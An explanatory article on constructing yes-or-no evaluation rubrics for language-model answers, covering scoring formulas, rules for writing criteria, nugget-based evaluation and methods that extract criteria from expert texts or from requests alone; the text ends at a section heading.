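# Constructing Binary Evaluation Rubrics with Language Models and Human Review

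## What is a binary rubric, and what makes a criterion usable?

A binary rubric is a list of yes-or-no requirements for grading an answer. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays more consistently. Researchers have adapted them to large language models because much of what these models now write can't be checked against a single correct answer. For example, a ten-page report on the gold market can be good in many ways. With a rubric, the grader checks whether the report gives a particular price, explains a particular rise, and puts particular figures in a table, rather than judging its overall quality. Developers use the resulting scores to compare systems and, increasingly, as a reward signal in training.

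The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. It requires the criteria to be written in words, organised in relation to one another, divided into independent units, and phrased so that different graders can check each one and get the same result. It also classifies rubrics by granularity as holistic, analytic or atomic. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, and an analytic rubric gives a mark on each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and style. Binary rubrics are atomic, which means that every criterion is reduced to a minimal true-or-false proposition and the grader decides only whether it holds.

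A *criterion* is one yes-or-no requirement, and a *rubric* is the full list of criteria for one task. The *judge model* is the language model that reads an answer and marks each criterion met or not met. People can also do the judging, but there are soon too many verdicts for them to make. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems against 9,430 criteria, which required about 75,000 verdicts.

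Researchers use "rubric" for both the whole list and a single item, and confusing the two can change an apparent count by a factor of seventy. Li and colleagues report 9,430 "rubrics" for 132 tasks, meaning 9,430 criteria in 132 rubrics. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a comparable benchmark, reports more than 2,500 rubrics in its abstract and then describes 101 prompts, each with 20 to 43 criteria.

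Rubrics also differ in how many tasks they serve. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares three levels: five fixed criteria for every medical query, 37 criteria that many queries share, and criteria specific to one query. A list of the facts a particular answer should contain must be query-specific. Somebody has to write a new list for every task, which is why people are interested in having a language model write the first draft.

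### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is the share of criteria met:

score = criteria met / all criteria

Li and colleagues score an answer by the percentage of criteria it meets, so an answer that meets 32 of 71 scores 45.1%. Every criterion has equal weight, whether it concerns a central finding or a birth date.

The alternative gives each criterion a weight, and lets some weights be negative:

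score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

A negative criterion describes a fault. If the answer has the fault, the criterion is "met" and its weight comes off the total. Only positive weights enter the denominator, so an answer with every merit and no fault scores exactly 1. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to +5, and treat criteria at ±4 or ±5 as mandatory and the rest as optional. (Their formula also allows half credit for a partly met criterion, which lowered agreement between judge models and people.)

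HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses the same formula with points from −10 to +10 and raises any negative score to 0. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four criteria. A clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose joint is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician in its first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The tested answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never told the clinician to call anyone. It therefore got 7 − 10 = −3 of a possible 25 points, a score of −0.12, which is raised to 0.

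If the same answer had opened with a call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. The whole difference comes from that one omission, which affects the score twice because one criterion awards points for calling for help and another deducts points for failing to. A penalty this large may be appropriate for an emergency, but no single weight shows its full size, because it depends on all the criteria that cover the point.

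*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out negative criteria on the ground that any fault can be rewritten as the corresponding merit. This is correct for choosing the better of several answers to the same prompt, the paper's purpose, because the rewriting adds the same constant to every answer's score. But it changes the normalised score. If the haemophilia rubric gave 10 points for directing the user to emergency help, instead of taking away 10 for not doing so, the answer above would get 7/35, or 0.20, instead of 0. An average over many tasks therefore depends on whether the writers phrased their criteria as merits or faults.

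### What the unweighted score hides

Without explicit weights, the number of criteria on a subject determines how much that subject counts towards the score. This effect is large in DeepResearch Bench II, a benchmark for deep research systems, which search the web, read many pages and write a long report. Li and colleagues sort its criteria into information recall (finding the right facts), analysis (drawing the conclusions the task calls for) and presentation (organising the result well). The last column of the table shows the scores of OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, the strongest system in their original test.

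| Dimension | Average criteria per task | Share of criteria | o3's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information recall | 52.9 | 74.2% | 39.98 |
| Analysis | 12.8 | 17.9% | 49.85 |
| Presentation | 5.7 | 7.9% | 89.16 |
| Total | 71.3 | 100% | 45.40 |

Weighting the three scores by the number of criteria in each dimension gives 45.6, close to the published total of 45.40, whereas a plain average would give 59.7. The small gap presumably arises because the benchmark scores each task separately and the mix of criteria varies between tasks. For a newer system, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) lists 46.42 for recall, 60.69 for analysis and 83.13 for presentation. The same weighting gives 51.9, close to the reported total of 51.35.

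So a gain of ten points in recall raises the total by about 7.4 points, and the same gain in analysis raises it by 1.8. In the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best analysis score of the eight systems but came third overall, and Grok had the second-best presentation score but came sixth. Li and colleagues report that even the strongest systems failed more than half the criteria. Those failures are mainly facts that an expert's article contains and the system's report lacks. Systems have since scored above 50%, with a top score of 56.1% on the leaderboard on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page, which covers 130 of the tasks and 9,287 criteria.

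The number of criteria about a topic also determines how much that topic counts within a dimension. Li and colleagues gave their drafting model a sample rubric about the museologist Peter van Mensch. Of the rubric's 67 recall criteria, 38 each check for a single bibliography entry. A system that described his career and theories perfectly but left out the list of works would fail more than half of the recall criteria.

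Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, object to flat checklists for a related reason. A report on an oil producer may pass many checks by listing output, reserves and costs, without ever comparing the firm with its peers. They therefore group their binary checks under a tree of analytical questions and average within each question first, so that extra checks on a question don't add to its weight. Suppose a report fails both checks on one question and passes all eight on another. Its flat score is 80%, but its average over the two questions is 50%. Someone must still decide how much weight each question gets. Wang and colleagues explicitly give double weight to questions that only a minority of expert reports address, because they want to reward analytical depth.

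### Rules for writing a criterion

A rubric score depends on the quality of its criteria. Li and colleagues require each criterion to be necessary, atomic, content-bearing and exact about numbers. Other groups have set much the same requirements.

An item is necessary if leaving it out would make an answer to the task worse. A true statement can fail this test. In an early evaluation of answers to "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six facts and marked three as vital: that he was an actor, that he had an accident, and his treatment. "States that Reeve wrote an autobiography" is accurate, but it is a bad requirement for a short definition, unlike "States that Reeve was an actor". The usual fix is to delete an unnecessary item or, if the scoring has weights, make it optional. Rubrics drawn from a long article are always at risk of including such items, because much of the article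 is correct but irrelevant to the task.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) offers a workable test for atomicity, which is that a criterion should contain exactly one requirement that can fail independently. Li and colleagues warn their drafting model against a criterion that covers both the cancer drug Axitinib and the removal of the molecule NADH. If an answer discusses only Axitinib, neither verdict is correct, because "met" credits the answer with something it lacks and "not met" ignores a correct statement. Their fix starts with "Mentions Axitinib" and adds a separate criterion on how the drug relieves oxygen shortage and improves immunotherapy. That second criterion still fails the test, since an answer could mention the oxygen shortage but omit the immunotherapy. The first criterion in the van Mensch sample also combines two requirements, that van Mensch was born in 1947 and that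 he is Dutch.

How far to split criteria is partly a matter of judgement. When all criteria have equal weight, splitting one also gives its content more weight in the total score. In a second sample rubric, about circuits for reading computer memory, thirteen criteria each require a complete table row with four filled cells. Strict splitting would turn these into 52 criteria, and the table would far outweigh the rest of the task. For rubrics with a tree structure, *From Structure to Validity* allows a valid compound criterion to stay as a branch, with only its atomic parts counted as final scoring items.

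The third rule, that a criterion be content-bearing, is the main difference between DeepResearch Bench II and earlier benchmarks. A content-bearing criterion states the expected content, so the judge model doesn't have to supply the right answer. In their protocol, Li and colleagues give "Gave reasons for labor loss" as a bad criterion and correct it to "stated that labor loss in small cities is due to job-structure mismatch". A judge model can use the first version to confirm that a report offers reasons, but it would have to rely on its own knowledge to confirm that they are correct.

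Li and colleagues take their main contrasting example from HealthBench, where one criterion reads "Briefly describes common causes of muscle weakness in infants". Although this is short and covers a single topic, grading it takes medical knowledge, and a judge model without that knowledge will pass an answer that confidently lists the wrong causes. A content-bearing version would have a separate criterion for each cause, such as "States that spinal muscular atrophy can cause muscle weakness in infants" and another for infant botulism, which any careful reader could grade. Li and colleagues concede that the HealthBench wording is workable in medicine or programming, where a judge model can be expected to know the field. They reject it for deep research because the system has to find the facts, and a criterion that only names a topic tests whether the report was well planned but not whether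 its information is right.

The instructions in *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating rubrics automatically, also call for criteria specific enough for a grader without specialised knowledge. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) applies the same rule to culture. If a criterion depends on what a native speaker would know, a judge can apply it fairly only if the criterion states that knowledge. Li and colleagues apply the rule to references. They rule out "Gilbert (2016) reported…" and require the title of the study, so that the judge model can recognise the work without looking it up.

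Content-bearing criteria fix one answer in advance, so an answer that gives a different but equally valid cause gets no credit for it. If the criteria come from a single expert's article, they also inherit that expert's choice of what to discuss. Wang and colleagues measured this second effect in Chinese financial research by pooling the analytical questions that experts ask about each type of subject. The median report covered only 54% of them. When each task was graded only on the questions its own source report had addressed, the scores of the systems under test rose by 10.5 points, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the ranking from the full set, where 1 would mean an identical order. Their criteria specify what to analyse but leave the conclusions open, so these figures reflect only the expert's choice of topics. A rubric that also fixes the conclusions depends even more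 on its source.

A criterion that tests a number should state the number, because a vague one is too easy to pass. "Reports what share of viruses contain host sequences" accepts any percentage, so it should be written as "States that 4.8% of viruses contain host sequences". Li and colleagues require a check for each value, and allow a margin of error only where the figure must be calculated from others. The haemophilia rubric breaks this rule when it rewards "specific dosing" without naming a dose, because the judge model can then check only that an answer gives a number, not that the number is correct.

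Presentation criteria mostly don't follow these rules. One in the van Mensch sample combines three requirements (clear subheadings, precise language and coherent logic), two of which are matters of taste. Presentation scores are far higher than the others, between 75 and 92 in the original test. Loose wording may be part of the reason, though language models are also good at formatting.

Shen and colleagues, at Meta, add a requirement that concerns the list as a whole: its criteria should not repeat one another. Their argument is statistical. Take a rubric whose job is to pick the better of two answers. Each criterion has an edge μ, the degree to which its verdict leans towards the truly better answer, and some noise around that. Write w for the weights and Σ for the covariance of the noise, which records how far the criteria err together. Under the paper's assumptions the chance of picking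 the wrong answer is at most

exp(−½ · (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

so a good rubric makes the fraction large. With m equally weighted criteria that all have the same edge μ, the same noise variance σ² and a correlation ρ between any two, the fraction becomes

m·μ² / (σ²·(1 + (m − 1)·ρ))

A long rubric can contain much less information than its length suggests if its criteria are correlated. Ten criteria with a correlation of 0.5 provide only 1.8 times as much information as one, compared with ten times if they were independent (ρ = 0). Adding more criteria with the same correlation never raises the figure to 2.

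Repetition also skews a plain percentage of criteria met. In the memory-circuit sample, one criterion checks that the written survey gives a certain amplifier's main drawback, a loss of speed, and another checks that the table does too. Both checks are justified because the task asks for a survey and a table, but a system that never found the fact loses credit twice for the same omission.

### Nuggets, the forerunner

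Binary criteria predate the language models they are now used to grade. In 2003, Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed a way to score computer-generated answers to questions such as "What is mold?". Earlier contests had used questions with one short right answer, but a definition can be partly right, and graders who gave marks out of ten interpreted the scale differently. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees instead had assessors list "information nuggets", which she defined as facts that an assessor can judge to be either present in a response or absent from it. The assessors then marked some nuggets as vital, and the Reeve list above is one of theirs. Two assessors judged every answer independently, and their rankings of the eight entries differed only in the order of two with nearly equal scores.

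Voorhees also saw that if only hits counted, a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection, which contains every nugget. Counting wrong or superfluous statements would have solved the problem, but assessors found it impractical to list everything a response contained, so she used length instead. Each correct nugget, vital or not, added 100 characters to the answer's length allowance, and text beyond the allowance lowered a precision score. Her final measure combined precision with recall of the vital nuggets, and treated recall as five times as important.

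The unweighted rubric score is nugget recall extended to analysis and presentation, without the length penalty. A report gains credit for each criterion it meets and loses none for padding or for false statements that no criterion covers. Negative criteria are one remedy, if the person writing them can foresee the mistakes.

Researchers first used language models in this tradition to write nuggets. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method for a 2024 contest run by TREC, NIST's series of retrieval evaluations. GPT-4o read the documents relevant to a query and built up a list of at most 30 facts, each no longer than twelve words. It then labelled each fact "vital" or "okay", and the program kept the top 20. For a question about African rulers and the triangular trade, one vital nugget was "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms". The main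 score was the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supported. Human assessors also edited some of the model's lists and wrote others from scratch, so the study was an early test of the division of labour now common in rubric construction. In January 2026, *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* described nugget-based evaluation as the standard for long answers.

### The four stages of construction

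The criteria in DeepResearch Bench II, which Mercor's leaderboard page describes as expert-written, are based on articles that experts wrote. A language model turned the articles into criteria, and people then corrected them. Li and colleagues designed this process in four stages, each to remove different faults. In extraction, the model drafts a task and its criteria from a published expert article, so that the standard comes from a specialist's work and not from the model's own idea of a good answer. Self-evaluation is an automatic filter against invented content. A judge model grades the article against the draft rubric, and if the article meets fewer than 90% of the recall or the analysis criteria, the drafting model starts again. In manual cleaning, annotators remove contradictory and redundant criteria and reword ambiguous ones. In expert refinement, specialists correct problems that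 only they are likely to notice, such as criteria that agree with the article but are not needed for the task, subtle errors that survived the filter, and important points that the draft left out.

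## How does a language model extract criteria from an expert's text?

The drafting model in DeepResearch Bench II works from a single expert article, so the choice of article largely determines what the rubric can contain.

### Choosing the articles

Li and colleagues started from the tasks of an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, which follows the mix of topics in real users' queries. For these tasks they looked for open-access reports on the same or similar questions in journals, conference proceedings and the publications of companies and governments. They kept only reports under Creative Commons licences that let others adapt the text. From these they picked by hand the articles that passed four tests:

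- The work requires extensive gathering of publicly available information.
- Its conclusions involve substantial synthesis and analysis.
- Its findings don't depend on physical experiments.
- Others could reproduce the analysis without complex data mining or machine-learning models that behave randomly.

The tasks must require gathering and synthesizing information, which makes them demanding, but the limits on experiments and computation keep them possible for a system that can only search, read and write.

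This left 132 articles, one per task, with half the tasks in English and half in Chinese. The articles include an OECD report on competition in cloud computing, a review of treatments for the skin condition melasma and a survey of story elements in one genre of manga. Many are literature reviews, which suit the purpose because a reader can look up most of their statements elsewhere. A few, such as a stock assessment of chub mackerel in the Pacific, are original modelling studies that a system could hardly repeat from web pages alone. The rules allow for this by letting a task cover only part of an article's question, as long as it still needs both information gathering and real analysis.

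### Working backwards to a task

The drafting model treats part of the article, perhaps one subsection or table, as the reference answer. It writes a task that this part would answer, then turns it into criteria. In the prompt, Li and colleagues define the tested system's goal as producing content as similar as possible to all or part of the human-written article, so the standard is agreement with the source.

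The output always contains the task, the criteria in three groups (recall, analysis and presentation) and a list of blocked sources. Li and colleagues compare the division between recall and analysis to that between facts and viewpoints. The blocked list gives the source article's title and authors. A system under test must not use this article because it could copy the expected answers from it.

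Thirteen notes add detail. The task should sound like a request from a user who isn't an expert and can't name specialised methods. It should specify the columns if critical data belong in a table, and set a cut-off date that matches the article if the subject is fast-moving. The model may also avoid the article's most subjective parts, since no system is likely to arrive at the same opinions.

The criteria should cover the whole task and number between 50 and 200. If there are too many, the model must narrow the task instead of dropping criteria. Narrowing the task keeps the criteria complete but doesn't keep out trivial ones. The thirteen notes omit the protocol's rule that every criterion be necessary, and a model that finds only thirty important points in a passage must add twenty more or widen the task.

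The prompt also includes two finished examples, which don't always follow the notes. According to one note, the model shouldn't list the methods or companies that a system should look for, because finding them is part of the research. The example on memory circuits names all thirteen circuit designs by their abbreviations, in the order the answer should present them, which no ordinary user could have done. A drafting model may well imitate the examples where they conflict with the notes.

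### What the van Mensch example rewards

The other example, on the museologist Peter van Mensch, has 89 criteria. Its source, Bruno Brulon Soares's *A History of Museology*, is not among the 132 articles, so the rubric appears to be a demonstration rather than a scored task. It still matters to the benchmark because the drafting model reads it before writing every rubric. Three-quarters of its criteria concern recall, almost exactly the same share as in the whole benchmark.

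The table sorts the criteria by subject. The last column is a judgement about what someone researching the same task would write without having seen Brulon Soares's text.

| Subject | Criteria | Share | Would a good independent answer meet them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and career | 12 | 13% | Nearly all |
| Theories | 17 | 19% | Most, though other sources may divide the ideas differently |
| List of works | 38 | 43% | Only those for the important works |
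| Interpretation | 19 | 21% | Some; others need this source's reading of events |
| Presentation | 3 | 3% | Two of the three |

The task asks for van Mensch's education, appointments and roles, so any competent biography would say that he began teaching at the Reinwardt Academy in Amsterdam in 1978, became a professor in 2006 and led ICOFOM, the international committee for museology, from 1989 to 1993. Criteria that require these facts are safe. The criteria on his theories are nearly as safe, because the task mentions most of what they cover, including the "seven transitions" he proposed and his terms *musealia* and *musealisation*.

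The task asks for a complete list of major works, and a good answer would certainly include the 1992 doctoral dissertation. There is much less reason to include a single page in *Museological News* or two pages on museology and the environment, but each of these counts as much as the dissertation. A short piece from 1987 has two criteria, apparently because it was published in English and French. Most of the criteria for works include page numbers, and the judge model has instructions to accept only exact figures, so an answer that gives only titles and years could fail all of those criteria.

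The list also stops in 2004, partway through an entry that closes with "(ends here as in the original)". The passage Li and colleagues used must have broken off there. Van Mensch didn't retire until 2011, but a fuller bibliography would get no credit for work after 2004.

Several analysis criteria concern his motives. One requires the answer to explain that he chose Zagreb for his doctorate because he wanted to systematise the museology of Central Europe. A well-informed writer could doubt this or never consider it. Others involve little analysis. The two on his management model restate recall criteria and add only that the model's parts "aim" at the coordination and interaction already described.

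One presentation criterion is nearly impossible to meet because it requires the section on his works to cover "all items listed in the rubric", and the tested system never receives the rubric. The judge model may not receive the full list either, since it grades criteria in batches of fifty.

The rubric favours compilation over theory and interpretation. A report with the biography and the full bibliography but nothing on theory would meet 50 of the 89 criteria, while one with the biography, all the theories and all the interpretations but no bibliography would meet 48.

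The task partly justifies the rubric, because it asks for a list with no representative work missing. But the model writes the task after the article that serves as its answer. Whether a criterion is necessary depends on the task, and the model writes both, so it can make any detail of the article necessary by asking for it. Human reviewers can remove such details later, but only if they question the task as well as the criteria.

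### Taking fewer criteria from each source

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) kept at most eight criteria per question, which leaves less room for trivia than a longer list. The researchers collected survey articles from leading venues and had GPT-4.1-mini turn individual sections into questions with short reference answers, producing 21,400 questions in 75 fields. The model also estimated how much experts' answers to each question would vary, and they dropped every question that scored above 4 out of 10. It matters less whose survey the criteria come from when all experts would say much the same, but the benchmark therefore leaves out many of the questions on which experts differ.

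The same model then drafted two sets of criteria for each question, one from the question and the reference answer, and the other from only the question and its own knowledge. Each set had four criteria on information, two on depth of explanation and two that required citing a particular paper. The model merged the sets, removed duplicates, ranked the rest by importance and kept the top eight. The program also discarded criteria that cited papers it couldn't find in Google Scholar. About 61% of the final criteria came from the surveys.

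Thirty-one annotators at PhD level, about half of them in natural language processing, rated the results. They judged that 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in an answer. Yifei and colleagues also compared the merged lists with lists drawn from the survey alone and from the model's knowledge alone. The three hardly differed in relevance. Between 84% and 86% of criteria deserved a sentence or more, and leaving out a criterion would have made the answer worse for 69% to 74% of them. The merged lists had more criteria whose omission would do moderate or serious damage. The lists from the model's knowledge alone had the most faults, with 11% of criteria empty, unclear or wrong. Some criteria in these lists cited papers that don't exist.

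So the survey text seems to have improved the accuracy of the criteria more than their relevance. This may not hold for DeepResearch Bench II, because most of the ResearchQA criteria only name a topic. Anyone who understood a question about blood-pressure drugs and sleep apnoea could ask whether the answer discusses the effect of diuretics on the apnoea, but they would need a source to write a criterion that states the size of the effect.

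The criteria capture part of what experts prefer. When a judge model compared two answers directly, its choice matched the experts' 71% of the time, and adding the criteria raised this to 74%. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time.

Even a list of eight criteria can reflect one author's choices. One question was how recent research has cut the training time of BERT, an early language model. The tested system described several methods, with references. The first criterion required it to cite a 2019 paper on a method called LAMB, and the second required it to explain LAMB in detail. Yifei and colleagues phrase their criteria as yes-or-no questions but grade them on a five-point scale, on which the answer scored "not at all" for the citation and "barely" for the explanation. Across the benchmark, the best system fully met fewer than 11% of the citation criteria, partly because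 of weak citing and partly because a system can choose good papers other than those in the survey.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, addressed this problem in the prompt. They wanted to train a model to write research plans, and used published papers as the source of goals and criteria. Llama 4 Maverick reads a paper and describes up to three ideas that it identifies as new. For each idea, it writes a research goal, 15 criteria and a reference solution. The goal describes the problem the researchers faced without revealing their solution.

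Claude 4 Sonnet then checks each candidate's goal and criteria against written guidelines and removes five criteria that break the guidelines or overlap with others. It also grades the reference solution against the remaining ten, since a low score would suggest a problem with the goal, the criteria or the solution. The program keeps the candidate with the best average score, so each paper supplies one goal and ten criteria.

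Goel and colleagues forbid criteria about a paper's results, because they can't be predicted when the plan is written, and about minor details of its solution, because the goal may have several valid solutions. This rule would have excluded most of van Mensch's short articles. But it is hard to apply. In one of their examples, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. One criterion says that the method should use consecutive versions of the documentation to decide when to stop revising. This looks like the original paper's stopping rule. A plan that stopped when performance on test tasks levelled off might be just as good but would fail this criterion.

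Twenty-five machine-learning experts assessed the criteria for 100 goals, with three experts per goal, as part of a 225-hour study that also compared research plans. The criteria averaged 4.3 out of 5. About 84% scored at least 4, meaning that a good plan would probably have to satisfy them. A score of 3 meant that a good plan might take another approach. The experts therefore considered about one criterion in six optional at best, even after the selection step. The 84% is also somewhat inflated by criteria that repeat requirements the goal states outright, since few experts would call those unnecessary. Half the criteria in the example above are of this kind. The experts did not rate whether the lists had left anything out.

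In a test with a small model, adding the extracted criteria to seven general guidelines during training raised the share of criteria that its plans met on held-out goals from 20.9% to 29.7%. Choosing the best candidate from each paper added little. Without that step, the share was 28.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Pooling many sources

The main objection to extracting a rubric from one article is that ranking and selection can remove trivia but can't add what the author left out. The obvious reply is to use many sources, and Wang and colleagues test this most directly.

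One study sorted 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions into 99 types, with a median of 30 reports per type. Reports of the same type address the same kind of question about different subjects, such as how different oil and gas producers operate. A model breaks each report into questions and conclusions, then matches the questions across reports, and a second model checks the matches. A question is normally kept only if at least three reports address it. The first model then uses the passages that answer the question to work out what any good answer would contain, whatever the company or date, and divides this into binary checks.

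One question, for example, is what gives an oil producer an advantage over comparable firms and whether the advantage can last. It comes from 14 of the 21 reports on such producers, each about a different firm. The checks include whether a report names the firm's peers and compares them on the same measures. A negative criterion applies to reports that compare the firm only with the industry average.

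The median report covered 54% of the questions for its type, or 53% when each report is left out of choosing the questions it is measured against. Differences of opinion among experts don't explain all of the missing coverage, since reports on individual companies covered 73%, retrospective reviews covered only 33%, and longer reports covered more than shorter ones.

Wang and colleagues tested how many reports are enough by drawing reports at random, keeping only the questions those reports supported, and scoring ten systems again. The table shows how well the new rankings agreed with the ranking on all questions, where 1 means an identical order. For comparison, it also shows the agreement for the same number of questions chosen at random.

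| Reports per type | Questions covered | Agreement with full ranking | Agreement with random questions | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 24% |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0% |

With one report per type, the quirks of individual authors didn't fully cancel out, even over a hundred tasks. The leader changed in 24% of draws, compared with 7% for random questions. Three reports were enough to keep the same leader, and ten nearly reproduced the full ranking.

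In the same experiment, scores rose by 10.5 points when each task was graded only on the questions from its own source report. About half of this rise occurred because single reports contain more of the common questions, which systems answer better. Random sets with the same mix of common and rare questions raised scores by 5.6 points. The other 4.9 points may arise because a task written from a report tends to elicit the analyses that the report emphasised.

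These results come from one industry's reports in one language, and Wang and colleagues removed questions from a finished rubric instead of extracting a new one from each report. Pooling also has problems. A question that most analysts ask may be routine rather than important, and matching questions across reports introduces errors. When the first author checked 297 matches, 78% were faithful to the original question, 15% were partly faithful and 7% were wrong.

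The greatest cost is that pooled criteria of this kind can't be content-bearing, because reports on different firms share questions but not answers.

Several expert articles on the same narrow question would allow both pooling and criteria about specific content. The Pyramid method, an older way of evaluating summaries, similarly collects several reference summaries of the same material and gives more weight to facts that appear in more of them. Three independent accounts of van Mensch would probably all mention his dissertation, and few would mention the page in *Museological News*. Several such articles would be hard to find, since Li and colleagues needed a careful search to find one suitable, openly licensed article per task.

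Wikipedia has many openly licensed texts about related subjects. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from 48 Wikipedia articles and follows links up to three steps out, which gives a tree of about 1,500 subjects for each article. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which links to keep, then picks three groups of ten branches from each tree and writes a broad research question for each group. It also writes a criterion for every link in the group, using only evidence from the two linked subjects' Wikipedia pages. A report meets the criterion if it covers the relationship between those subjects. The benchmark has 144 tasks and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per task.

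Every criterion therefore has a documented basis, but a good answer may not need to meet it. The question must not list the linked subjects, so a system has to answer without being told which of several hundred relationships the rubric contains. Human reviewers rated all 144 questions good for research value and for being answerable from public sources. They did not assess whether a good answer would need each relationship.

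There is some evidence that the criteria differ greatly in value. Three experts rated 72 reports, and their overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.60 with the plain percentage of criteria met, but 0.83 with a score that accounted for each link's place in the tree. That score measures breadth with equal weight for each main branch, and depth with extra credit for following a chain of related subjects.

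Selection remains a problem when a rubric draws on many pages, because a model then chooses which links matter. Huang and colleagues tested this by rebuilding ten tasks with a different model, Kimi K2.6. The score of Claude Opus 5, the best system on the original benchmark, fell from 56.8% to 40.2%. Its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, and over GPT-5.6 Sol from 10.2 to 6.0, although its lead over the weakest of the four systems grew slightly. The order of the average scores stayed the same. Ten tasks are too few to prove that Claude benefits when another Claude model chooses the criteria, but the drop of more than 16 points shows that a score can depend heavily on which model builds the rubric, even when both models use the same encyclopedia.

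## How does a model write criteria when it has only the request?

Most requests come without an expert article that answers them. A model writing criteria for such a request has to rely on the request's wording, its own knowledge, or criteria that people wrote for similar requests. In one HealthBench question, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric, which *RubricRAG* reproduces, has 14 criteria. An answer earns ten points for telling her that staff will arrange an urgent transfer, and seven for telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. It loses ten for advising anyone to pull hard on the baby's head.

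### The early checklist methods

TICK, which Jonathan Cook and colleagues published in 2024, is the simplest method. A language model turns the instruction into yes-or-no questions in one step, and the score is the share answered "yes". For the labour request, a TICK-style list might include "Does the response explain what to do if complications arise?" and "Does the advice suit a health post without a surgery unit?" Both questions are clearly necessary because they follow directly from the request. But neither is content-bearing, so the judge model has to rely on its own medical knowledge to answer them.

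Criteria written from the request alone can work well with a strong judge. Zhou and Tan (2026) tested TICK in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that reimplements ten checklist methods, with GPT-5 as the judge. They used 100 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be preferred. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15.

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which came out a few months before TICK, starts from the qualities that people want in a text. People choose dimensions such as fluency, divide them into sub-dimensions such as grammar and readability, and settle on seed questions. GPT-4o then adds questions on related aspects and splits each seed into narrower ones. For example, "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" led to a new question about incomplete sentences and a narrower one about the spelling of proper nouns.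 Finally, the model removes questions that repeat others or stray from the dimension.

For news summaries, 15 seed questions grew to 122, and the filter removed 11 of them. Filtering raised the average correlation with human ratings only from 0.479 to 0.482. Splitting quality into questions had a larger effect, raising the correlation across 12 judge models from 0.40 with marks on a scale to 0.48 with the checklist. Agreement between the judges rose from 0.19 to 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

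Lee and colleagues didn't let the model choose the sub-dimensions because its choices often departed from the benchmark's definitions. The benchmark's human annotators also departed from its definition of fluency as freedom from errors in grammar and formatting, often rating general readability instead. This may be why the checklist did worse on the fluency of poor texts.

CheckEval uses the same questions for every text of a given kind. One of them, "Is the overall message clear and easy to understand?", would apply to an answer to the woman in labour, but an answer that clearly told her to stay put and wait would pass.

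Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) designed *RocketEval* to make judging cheap. GPT-4o writes five to ten questions once for each request, and a much smaller model then uses them to grade any number of answers. Small models are poor judges on their own. One with 1.5 billion parameters gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the checklist questions when it answered each three times. Its main weakness was analysis, and its agreement with GPT-4o's scores rose from 36% to 70% when it was given GPT-4o's analysis of an answer.

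The checklist supplies some of that analysis in advance, and it can include the right answer. One request is for the date of the 15th day after Christmas 2024, in a particular file format. Its checklist has a content-bearing criterion, written without a source text, that checks whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025".

The small judge answers each question separately, and its confidence counts:

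item score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the item scores 0.75. This method raised Llama-3-8B's agreement with human preferences from 55.6% to 63.8%, close to the 64.7% agreement between people. Using six fixed questions about qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy instead lowered agreement to 46.9%. Wei and colleagues estimated that a thousand evaluations on a benchmark of 1,024 requests would cost $71, compared with $3,400 if GPT-4o were the judge.

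Any mistake or narrow assumption by the stronger model affects every later verdict. In an engineering problem about a thin-walled cylinder, one criterion requires a radial stress of −5 MPa, the value at the inner wall. Engineers often treat radial stress in such cylinders as negligible, but an answer that did so would fail the criterion. When Wei and colleagues used existing scores to learn weights for the seven criteria, this one got the largest weight, about twice an equal share. For the labour request, a RocketEval checklist could include the advice about raising the hips only if GPT-4o reproduced it correctly from its training. Zhou and Tan's version of the method also gives the model that writes the criteria a reference answer, which helps if the reference is right.

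Later researchers have used such checklists as rewards in training and generated them by comparing good answers with bad ones. They have not settled whether a list should be specific to the request. Zhou and Tan tried several methods of predicting which of 100 author replies to peer reviewers led the reviewer to change a rating. Lists written for each review did little better than chance, scoring 0.59 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A shared list based on dimensions from earlier research scored 0.67.

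### When checklists helped

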